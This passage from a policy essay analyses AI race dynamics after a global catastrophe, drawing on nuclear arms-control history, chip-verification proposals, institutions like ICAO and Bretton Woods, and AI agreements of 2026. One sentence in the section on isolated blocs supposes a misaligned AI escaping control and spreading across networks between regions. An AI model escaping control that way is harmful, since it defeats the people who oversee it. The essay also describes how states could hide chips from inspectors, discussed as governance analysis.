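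In most of these models, two near-equal blocs would be more dangerous than one clear leader, though usually less dangerous than three or more racing rivals. A war between the two could add to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Some survivors of a nuclear war might feel that way about the country that attacked them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slower safety research and greater impatience both make racing more likely. A ruined country could easily have both, since it might have lost many of its alignment researchers and urgently need the immediate benefits of AI.

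The best case for two blocs is that they can observe each other and both consider AI very dangerous. Pacing would then be possible, though at middling levels of danger they could still race if each expected the other to.

The safety of several blocs with little contact is harder to judge, because the models differ on what happens when rivals know little about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that this ignorance makes teams safer, because a team that can't see a close rival has no particular reason to panic. Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint harder to keep up, because a firm that can't see its rival can't respond if the rival cheats. Isolated blocs would have no agreement to cheat on at first, so Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit them better in the early years. Fudenberg and Koh's would matter more if the blocs later tried to slow down together.

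Armstrong's teams are also better informed than isolated blocs would be, because they know how many rivals they have and how capable those rivals are likely to be. A government without that knowledge might assume the worst. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for starting the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, after years of American work, Allied investigators had found that Germany was barely competing and was nowhere near having a bomb. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist who left because of the news.

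Isolation might also reduce the reward for being first, because blocs that didn't trade would not be competing for the same customers. Gan's three labs slow almost to a stop when speed earns no reward. The blocs would still have military reasons to be first, unless they were too far apart or too poor to threaten each other.

Isolated blocs might each build a dangerous AI, however fast they worked, whereas in Armstrong's model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If three blocs each ran an independent 5 percent risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone, the total risk would be about 14 percent. The world would be safer with a single power, even one that ran a 10 percent risk. Isolated blocs also couldn't learn from each other's accidents or share safety research.

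Separation could limit the damage if a disaster stayed within one bloc. An AI system that escaped control in North America could spread to Asia less easily if the networks between them no longer worked. How much this helps depends on whether a badly misaligned AI would remain a regional problem, a factor that none of these models includes.

### Whether a lone leader would be careful

A lead gives a developer time for safety work but doesn't ensure that it does that work. By McAleese's rough estimate, each year of alignment research lowers risk by one percentage point, so a nine-month lead would lower it by less than one point and a ten-year lead by about ten. To get the larger reduction, the leader would have to keep its researchers working on safety for a decade, with no visible rival and other urgent work for them to do.

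The models also assume that developers know how dangerous their AI is. If a lone leader wrongly believed its AI was safe, it would have no reason to slow down. Competing labs can find flaws in each other's work and publish them, and a rival government may point out a danger that officials at home would rather ignore. A project without rivals would lack these outside checks, and its mistakes would affect everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A hegemon might be just as secretive to protect its lead, as the United States was with the McMahon Act.

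A lone leader could replace some of these checks. It could pay independent teams to attack its systems, let foreign scientists inspect its safety work, or require several bodies to approve each new model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed could reduce the overall risk, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. All of this requires a government willing to let others delay it, and one that had just come through a world war might not be.

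Race models mostly leave out the separate danger of concentrated power. In Armstrong's model, the outcome counts as safe if the winner's AI does what the winner wants, even if that means helping a dictator rule the world permanently. The model's enmity term measures how much teams would mind another team winning, but it leaves out people who belong to no team. Gan's common rule also counts only what the labs could lose, so a hegemon that followed it could accept risks that everyone else would consider far too high.

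*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an ideal outcome in which no individual or small group could use AI to cause a catastrophe, and strong checks and balances kept control of AI from entrenching inequalities of power. A world with one AI power could meet the first condition more easily than a world with several, because fewer groups would have dangerous AI. The second condition would depend on institutions inside the leading country, since no foreign power could enforce it.

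If racing is the only risk considered, one clear leader is safer in these models than two hostile equals, provided the leader controls its own companies and takes the danger seriously. In Gan's calculations, the advantage is large enough that it would probably remain even if the numbers were badly wrong. It is much less clear that one leader would be better overall, because a single power could become a permanent dictatorship. Someone who considers lasting tyranny nearly as bad as extinction could reasonably prefer the risks of two cautious rivals to those of a single power that nobody could remove.

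## Checking compliance with AI agreements after a catastrophe

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international agency took control of atomic energy everywhere. This seems to be the only such offer a technological leader has made just after a world war, so it is the nearest precedent for an AI agreement after a catastrophe. The offer failed within a year, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspections would begin before the United States gave up its bombs.

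### The offer of 1946

Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the original plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first tried to design a system of inspections, but concluded unanimously that inspections alone could not work. A country needs much the same plants for atomic power as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was diverting material to bombs. By one estimate, a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the plant's own engineers, but few good scientists would want a career in auditing and policing. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

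The consultants instead proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because any such plant would break the rules. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have some on theirs.

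All this relied on nobody being able to make a bomb without uranium. The consultants noted that control would be vastly harder if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Advanced chips now play a similar role in AI, as long as only a few companies can make them.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no great power should be able to use its veto under the United Nations Charter to block that punishment. He thought there would be no time for debate, since a government that seized one of the agency's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

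Time magazine reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The columnist Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, agree and suggest that Baruch made so much of the veto in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

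The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Under the American plan, the agency would first survey uranium supplies worldwide, including in the Soviet Union. It would take over the plants later, and the United States would give up its bombs near the end, on a date to be negotiated. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with the bombs. Under his plan, governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and punish violators under their own laws.

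Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch's plan would have required it to disclose its research and supplies before the United States gave up anything important. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

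On December 30, 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about whether the American government meant its offer seriously and whether any offer could have succeeded. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* treats it as a serious attempt, while the historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed it as propaganda. The Soviet side is harder to judge because historians have seen fewer of its records. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But his bomb program was already under way, and Gromyko later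 said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would have failed for any of several reasons. They also mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. A fairer order of steps would have removed one Soviet objection, but Stalin would probably still have wanted a bomb.

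If a catastrophe left only one AI power, that power could easily repeat the American mistake by asking ruined countries to list their remaining chips before it accepted any limits itself.

### What inspectors give away

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often keep the same balance with fewer weapons, yet they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own side plan an attack. If any access sufficient to detect cheating would also reveal too much, the rivals will not reach an agreement, even if both want one. Soviet leaders had this problem in 1946, because a survey of their mines and plants would have given American planners a list of targets.

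A recent war would probably make it harder to agree on how much access inspectors should have. Each side would want to see more, having just learned what the other was willing to do. Each would also risk more by letting inspectors in if the war had left it with few data centers. If an inspector's notes help an enemy destroy two data centers, a country with a hundred of equal size loses 2 percent of its computing power, while a country with only five left loses 40 percent.

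A war might make some inspections easier to accept. If the enemy's satellites and bombers have already located every large data center, letting inspectors visit them would reveal little. The owner would worry more about exposing what the enemy had not found, such as stores of spare chips.

Recent experience with New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is discouraging. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. So a fairly mild pandemic interrupted the inspections, and a war in which the two countries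 weren't directly fighting each other helped keep them from resuming.

Vaynman's later work gives more reason for hope. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarizes her 2026 book, which argues that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest at home can make arms control possible. A catastrophe would cause a lot of both. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the horror of the Second World War made people seriously consider proposals they would normally have dismissed. But that openness did not last long, and much of the American support for international control disappeared during 1946.

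### Inspecting a defeated country or an equal

The victors of the First World War limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany from 1920 to 1927 and oversaw the destruction of more than 30,000 guns and over four million rifles. They could not inspect what Germany did abroad. Germany's army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and its navy used a front company in the Netherlands to design submarines.

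The Allies knew about many of the violations anyway. In 1935 Hitler announced that he was bringing back conscription, and nobody used force to stop him. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the American government is similarly reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If so, better detection would not be enough to make an AI agreement work.

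After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Before the war, international inspectors had regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq declared but had not discovered its large secret program to enrich uranium. After it, inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed trucks driving away with enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Even so, Iraq hid its biological weapons program from them for four years.

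Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so years later it could not prove they were gone. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because it believed Iraq still had such weapons, and found no stockpiles. In 1999, American newspapers had reported that US intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, the sort of danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

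The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other as equals, but only after decades of rivalry. Under their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, each country relied on its own surveillance, mainly by satellite, to check the other's compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. The inspections still missed some missiles. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had Soviet missiles of a banned type, which the Soviet Union had not declared.

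The worst compliance failure involved biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then built a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the program was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

Satellites can see large data centers, as they can missile silos, but AI research and copies of model weights are as easy to hide as germs in a laboratory. The American and Soviet governments could risk showing each other their silos because each had missile submarines that the other could not find. AI programs have no real equivalent to those submarines, since a large data center can't move.

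### How the AI proposals would work

Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June 2026 that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. But researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check compliance with one. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the job into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure that known chips are used according to the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check, three that use technical devices and three that rely on people.

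A chip registry would keep track of new chips, and owners would have to declare the ones they already had.

Inspectors would then visit the data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Counting chips doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. To let inspectors check that, a developer could give them a record of a training run, including copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors would repeat a few parts of the run on computers that both sides trusted and see whether they got the same results. Power meters would help show whether the declared runs accounted for all the work the data center had done. Baker and colleagues warn that much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

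Satellites could find undeclared data centers. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centers need unusual cooling equipment, but a thousand chips need only the kind of cooling units that hotels and hospitals have, and a hundred fit in a 12-meter container that looks ordinary from outside. Electricity records are less specific, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

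Chips could also keep records of their own work for inspectors to read. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually be the most precise method, but each side would have to trust whoever made the chips, and owners might have to replace older chips that are easy to tamper with.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects whistleblowers and staff interviews to be critical if governments need a verification system soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that states would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI, so some insiders would likely come forward.

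The last two columns of the table are judgments about how well each method would work after a catastrophe, because the proposals were not designed for that situation.

| Method | What it depends on | With one hegemon | With closed blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Few chipmakers, honest declarations and surviving records | Works for new chips if the hegemon controls the remaining plants | Each bloc can list its own chips, but outsiders can't check the list |
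| Data-center inspection | Access, safe travel and trained inspectors | The hegemon can demand entry abroad and refuse it at home | Possible only by treaty, and each side would fear revealing targets |
| Satellites | Working satellites, ground stations and analysts | Works if the hegemon kept its satellites | Probably the best method left, but only for blocs that have satellites |
| Power monitoring | Electricity records and a fairly stable grid | The hegemon can demand records, though blackouts would make them hard to read | Outsiders can see power plants and lines from above, but not the records |
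| On-chip mechanisms | Trusted designs and a supply of new chips | The hegemon can build them into every chip it sells | Blocs would not trust each other's chips, and many old ones lack the features |
| Whistleblowers | A safe way to report and somewhere to go | Foreigners can report to the hegemon, but its own citizens may have nowhere to turn | Few people could travel or get a message out |

A hegemon could check nearly every other party's compliance with an AI agreement, but not its own. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan tried to solve this problem by having the leader eventually hand over its own nuclear plants. An AI hegemon could similarly place some of its data centers under joint control, but it would have little reason to do so unless it wanted others to stop trying to compete.

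Closed blocs that made their own chips would weaken the registry and have fewer defectors. The scientist who revealed the Soviet biological weapons program defected during a business trip to Paris, and a bloc that allowed no foreign travel would give its scientists no such chance.

Checking rules on research itself would be harder still. A small team can often improve an algorithm without a large data center, so satellites would be of little use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance, including some for finding secret projects.

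Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about verification. They argue that it has worked when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and little of the economy depended on it. They expect a project to build superintelligence to meet both conditions. That is plausible in a rich country with spare data centers. After a catastrophe, though, a bloc might have to use the same few data centers for food distribution, power grids and AI training. Inspectors could then learn little from the size of a data center, and shutting one down to enforce an agreement could cost lives.

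### Half a million missing chips

Suppose 10 million AI chips existed before a war, and investigators later estimate that the war destroyed 60 percent of them, give or take 5 percentage points. About 4 million chips would remain, but the true number could be anywhere from 3.5 million to 4.5 million. The estimate could therefore omit as many as 500,000 working chips or include as many as 500,000 that were destroyed.

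For comparison, xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips. If the missing chips were H100s, they would have nearly half the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center.

They could also break any of the proposed limits on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so half a million would do about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The draft agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per training run. A developer with all the missing chips in one network would pass the lowest limit in less than an hour and a half and the highest in about 58 days.

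An error of 5 percentage points is not unusually large. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that companies have made 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million, or about 5 percent, unaccounted for even in peacetime and with most records intact.

The same error matters more when the damage is greater:

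| Share destroyed, within 5 percentage points | Estimated survivors | Possible range | Highest figure compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 million | 8.5 to 9.5 million | 1.1 times |
| 60% | 4 million | 3.5 to 4.5 million | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 1 million | 0.5 to 1.5 million | 3 times |

In the last case, a government could not tell whether its rival had 50% fewer chips than it thought or 50% more. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this uncertainty would make it harder for the two to slow down together. An overestimate could be as dangerous as an underestimate. A country accused of hiding chips that had burned in the war would, like Iraq, have no way to prove that they were gone.

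### Whether a ruined world would be easier to watch

After a nuclear war there would be much less electricity to run the missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. If nine in ten stopped working, about 34 to 133 would be left. Most of the smelters and cryptocurrency mines that look like data centers in electricity records would probably have stopped too. Half a million H100s need about 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. Perhaps few stations that large would still be running, and satellites could watch each of them.

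This is a good argument about large training runs in the first few years. It is weaker in three other respects.

Checking compliance would first require working satellites, because a bloc without them would know very little about the others. A nuclear explosion in space could damage many satellites at once, as an American test did in 1962, when far fewer were in orbit. The rockets and launch sites needed to replace them might also be gone.

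Second, chips that are switched off give out no heat. A government could store half a million of them in ordinary warehouses and connect them once its power supply recovered. It could also divide them among 5,000 containers of a hundred chips each, though training one model across so many sites would be slow. Watching power stations would therefore show how much AI a bloc could run now, but not how much it could run in five years.

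Third, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If an agreement lasted for decades, the amount of hardware needed to violate it would shrink until satellites could no longer find it. That might take longer after a catastrophe because fewer researchers would be working.

Poor visibility would also weaken the main alternative to a treaty, in which rivals threaten to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this arrangement could remain stable only if each side could see what the others were building. Closed blocs might not see enough of each other's work for either a treaty or sabotage threats to be effective.

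Governments could reduce some of this uncertainty in advance by recording the location of every large group of chips in a registry and keeping sealed copies in several countries. After a war, investigators could compare the registry with satellite pictures to work out which buildings had burned. They would still not know about chips moved after the last update.

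## Who would set common safety standards

Governments have to agree on rules before inspectors can check whether anyone is following them. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether rivals can do that without one dominant state behind them. The dispute grew out of an argument about the Great Depression.

### Whether rules need a leader

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so deep because no country took responsibility for stopping it. He thought that in a crisis, some country has to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending abroad and supply cash to failing banks. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to. The United States had the money, but it raised its tariffs and its lending abroad collapsed. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy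 needs exactly one country to act as stabilizer.

Stephen Krasner, Robert Gilpin and other political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open trade and common rules are most likely when one state dominates. Much of the reasoning is about who pays. Suppose a worldwide system for testing AI models would cost 30 a year and prevent damage worth 100. A dominant state that would suffer half of the damage saves 50, so it gains even if it pays the whole bill. If ten equal states would each suffer a tenth of the damage, each saves only 10, so none gains by paying alone and each would rather leave the bill to the others.

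Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, pointed out in 1985 that a small group of states can provide what a hegemon would. In the example, four of the ten states could each pay 7.5 and save 10, if each believed the system would fail without its contribution. If a catastrophe left only three equal blocs, each would save 33, so even one bloc could gain by paying the full cost of 30. But a bloc that pays for tests can't make another bloc's developers take them. Snidal also noted that a dominant state may force weaker states to pay for rules that mainly benefit the dominant state.

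Robert Keohane gave the best-known reply in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that states with common interests often fail to cooperate because they know too little about each other and would have to negotiate every deal from scratch. Institutions reduce both problems, and they can outlast the state that created them because they are easier to maintain than to create. Keohane also thought states could sometimes create new institutions without a hegemon. One of his main cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, when American dominance was fading. It is a weak example, since the United States was still the strongest member and had led the effort.

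The International Telegraph Union is a better precedent. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865 without Britain, the leading economic power, whose telegraphs were still privately owned. The union survived both world wars and is now part of the United Nations. The International Labour Organization survived the Second World War by moving from Geneva to Montreal. Technical bodies can apparently survive a catastrophe if enough of their member governments do.

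But the telegraph union had an easy job because its members wanted their messages to cross borders, so any country that ignored the common rules mostly hurt itself. Some AI rules, such as a shared format for reporting accidents, work the same way. Others require a developer to delay a model while its rivals go ahead, and a developer can gain by breaking them. Kindleberger's argument seems strongest for the second kind, because someone has to reward those who comply or punish those who don't.

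### Two conferences in 1944

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design the postwar monetary system. They created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. The United States was to supply $2.75 billion of the IMF's planned $8.8 billion, and it promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. In return, members agreed to keep their exchange rates stable and gradually let people exchange currencies freely.

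John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, had wanted a larger fund that would also charge countries for running persistent trade surpluses. The United States rejected the idea because it expected to run surpluses. By 1971 it was running deficits, and its government was complaining about other countries' surpluses.

The Soviet Union attended the conference and won the third-largest share in the IMF but never joined. Membership would have required it to disclose its gold reserves and other economic data. Its refusal resembles its later objection to the Baruch Plan, except that here the United States was offering money.

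The rules took years to work, even with American money. Britain began letting holders of pounds exchange them for dollars in July 1947, as its American loan required, but had to stop within six weeks because it was running out of dollars. The main European currencies became freely exchangeable only at the end of 1958. The United States stopped selling gold in 1971 and the fixed exchange rates soon collapsed, but the IMF continued and took on other work. Its survival supports Keohane's argument, although the United States still has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions.

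A leader can also abandon its own proposals. The American government promoted an International Trade Organization, and more than fifty countries signed its charter in Havana in 1948, but Congress never approved it. Governments relied instead on a provisional trade agreement until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

The second conference, on civil aviation, opened in Chicago that November with 52 countries present. American factories had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft, so the United States wanted airlines to compete freely. Britain wanted an international body to allocate routes. The two could not agree, and countries have mostly traded landing rights in pairs ever since. The delegates agreed much more easily on safety. They set up what became the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to write standards for navigation, radio, pilots' licenses and aircraft, and the first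 drafts drew heavily on American practice.

A country may depart from an ICAO standard if it reports the difference. But other members don't have to recognize its pilots' licenses and aircraft certificates unless they meet the minimum standards, so a country that wants foreign routes has a reason to comply. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, two years after flights began between Moscow and New York. Since 1992 the United States has checked whether other governments enforce ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to American airports.

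At both conferences, the leader had something others wanted. An AI hegemon could similarly sell chips or access to its best models only to countries that adopted its safety rules. If it exported neither, it would have to rely on threats.

### What the Cold War blocs agreed on

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was nearly a global catastrophe, and it produced two agreements within ten months. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, then joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from abroad. The three governments did not ban underground tests, largely because the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

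The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took longer to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the talks and submitted identical drafts in 1967, but the United States first had to drop a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. The Soviet Union feared the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In exchange, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament from the five recognized nuclear powers.

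The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the superpowers because it mainly restricted everyone else. France and China refused to join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. Still, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Two AI blocs might agree just as easily that nobody else should build advanced AI, but that would not reduce the danger from their own programs.

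Smallpox eradication needed even less trust. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the main campaign from 1967. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. It threatened both countries, infected only humans and left visible marks, so health workers could trace each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Neither country had to give up anything useful or let the other inspect a military site. But according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, the Soviet Union secretly prepared the virus as a weapon despite this cooperation.

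### The pandemic agreement of 2025

COVID-19 is the most recent test of what governments do after a worldwide shock. WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favor, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving the WHO, took no part in the final negotiations.

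The agreement asks drug companies that join a new sharing system to offer the WHO about 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests as they produce them, at least half of that as a donation. In return, the companies get quick access to samples and genetic data of dangerous germs. Members left the details of this exchange to a later annex, and no country could sign the agreement until the annex was finished. The agreement would then need 60 ratifications. It also denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

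An AI agreement negotiated at this speed might arrive after the AI transition was half over. Governments reached agreements much faster after the Cuban crisis, but only two or three of them were involved and the subjects were narrow. Nearly 200 governments negotiated the pandemic agreement, which dealt with money and patents. This suggests that a few surviving blocs could write rules sooner than today's United Nations could, if they were willing to talk.

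### AI agreements as of December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

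*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race.

The Paris Call of November 9 involves more governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the first day. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China.

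Developers who signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The declaration supports outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it sets no deadlines. The Canadian text leaves verification out of its list of urgent priorities, while the Dutch and Élysée versions include it. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

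On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had not signed a similar appeal seven weeks earlier. Governments that broadly agree about the danger are still signing different documents.

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under Trump in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). They then agreed to meet again in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis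 communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work.

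China is also building its own organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Asia Times counts 28 partner countries, mainly poorer ones, but may not be counting China itself. The organization's stated purpose is to help members cooperate on innovation, so it is not mainly a safety body.

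The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a nonbinding partnership to secure chip and mineral supplies. It had 24 signatories by late June, including Germany and the Netherlands. Like the Chinese organization, it is mostly about access to technology. But Tanner and colleagues also describe a planned system to certify where chip shipments come from, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. If it worked, it could be the start of a chip registry for one bloc.

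Only the United Nations includes every country. All 193 members could attend its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, where a 40-member scientific panel presented its first report. The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they feared politicizing the evidence. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups chose safety. The dialogue is authorized to meet only once more, in May 2027.

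On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

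The last column of the table is a judgment about what a catastrophe would do to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Participants | Main commitments | Enforcement | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None by law | Likely to lapse if the government took over the companies or told them to hurry |
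| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Shared testing methods, incident reports and the ability to shut models down | Left to national authorities | Testing methods could survive wherever the experts did |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | None | Useful in a pandemic; probably suspended in a war between the two |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | Cooperation on AI development | Still being set up | Could become the basis of a Chinese-led bloc |
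| UN dialogue and panel | All UN members | Discussion and scientific reports | None | Would depend on travel, funding and a working UN |

None of these arrangements has lasted long enough to develop many of the habits and records that make the institutions Keohane describes worth keeping. The 1865 telegraph union, by contrast, had been in daily use for almost fifty years when the First World War began.

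### If one power wrote the rules

In a strictly unipolar outcome, the most important safety rules would be those the hegemon applied to itself, because other countries would be too weak to build the most dangerous AI. The postwar cases give little reason to expect that it would bind itself tightly. The United States accepted some limits on its own trade and monetary policy, but it kept enough votes to block changes it disliked. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both superpowers exempted their own weapons from inspection.

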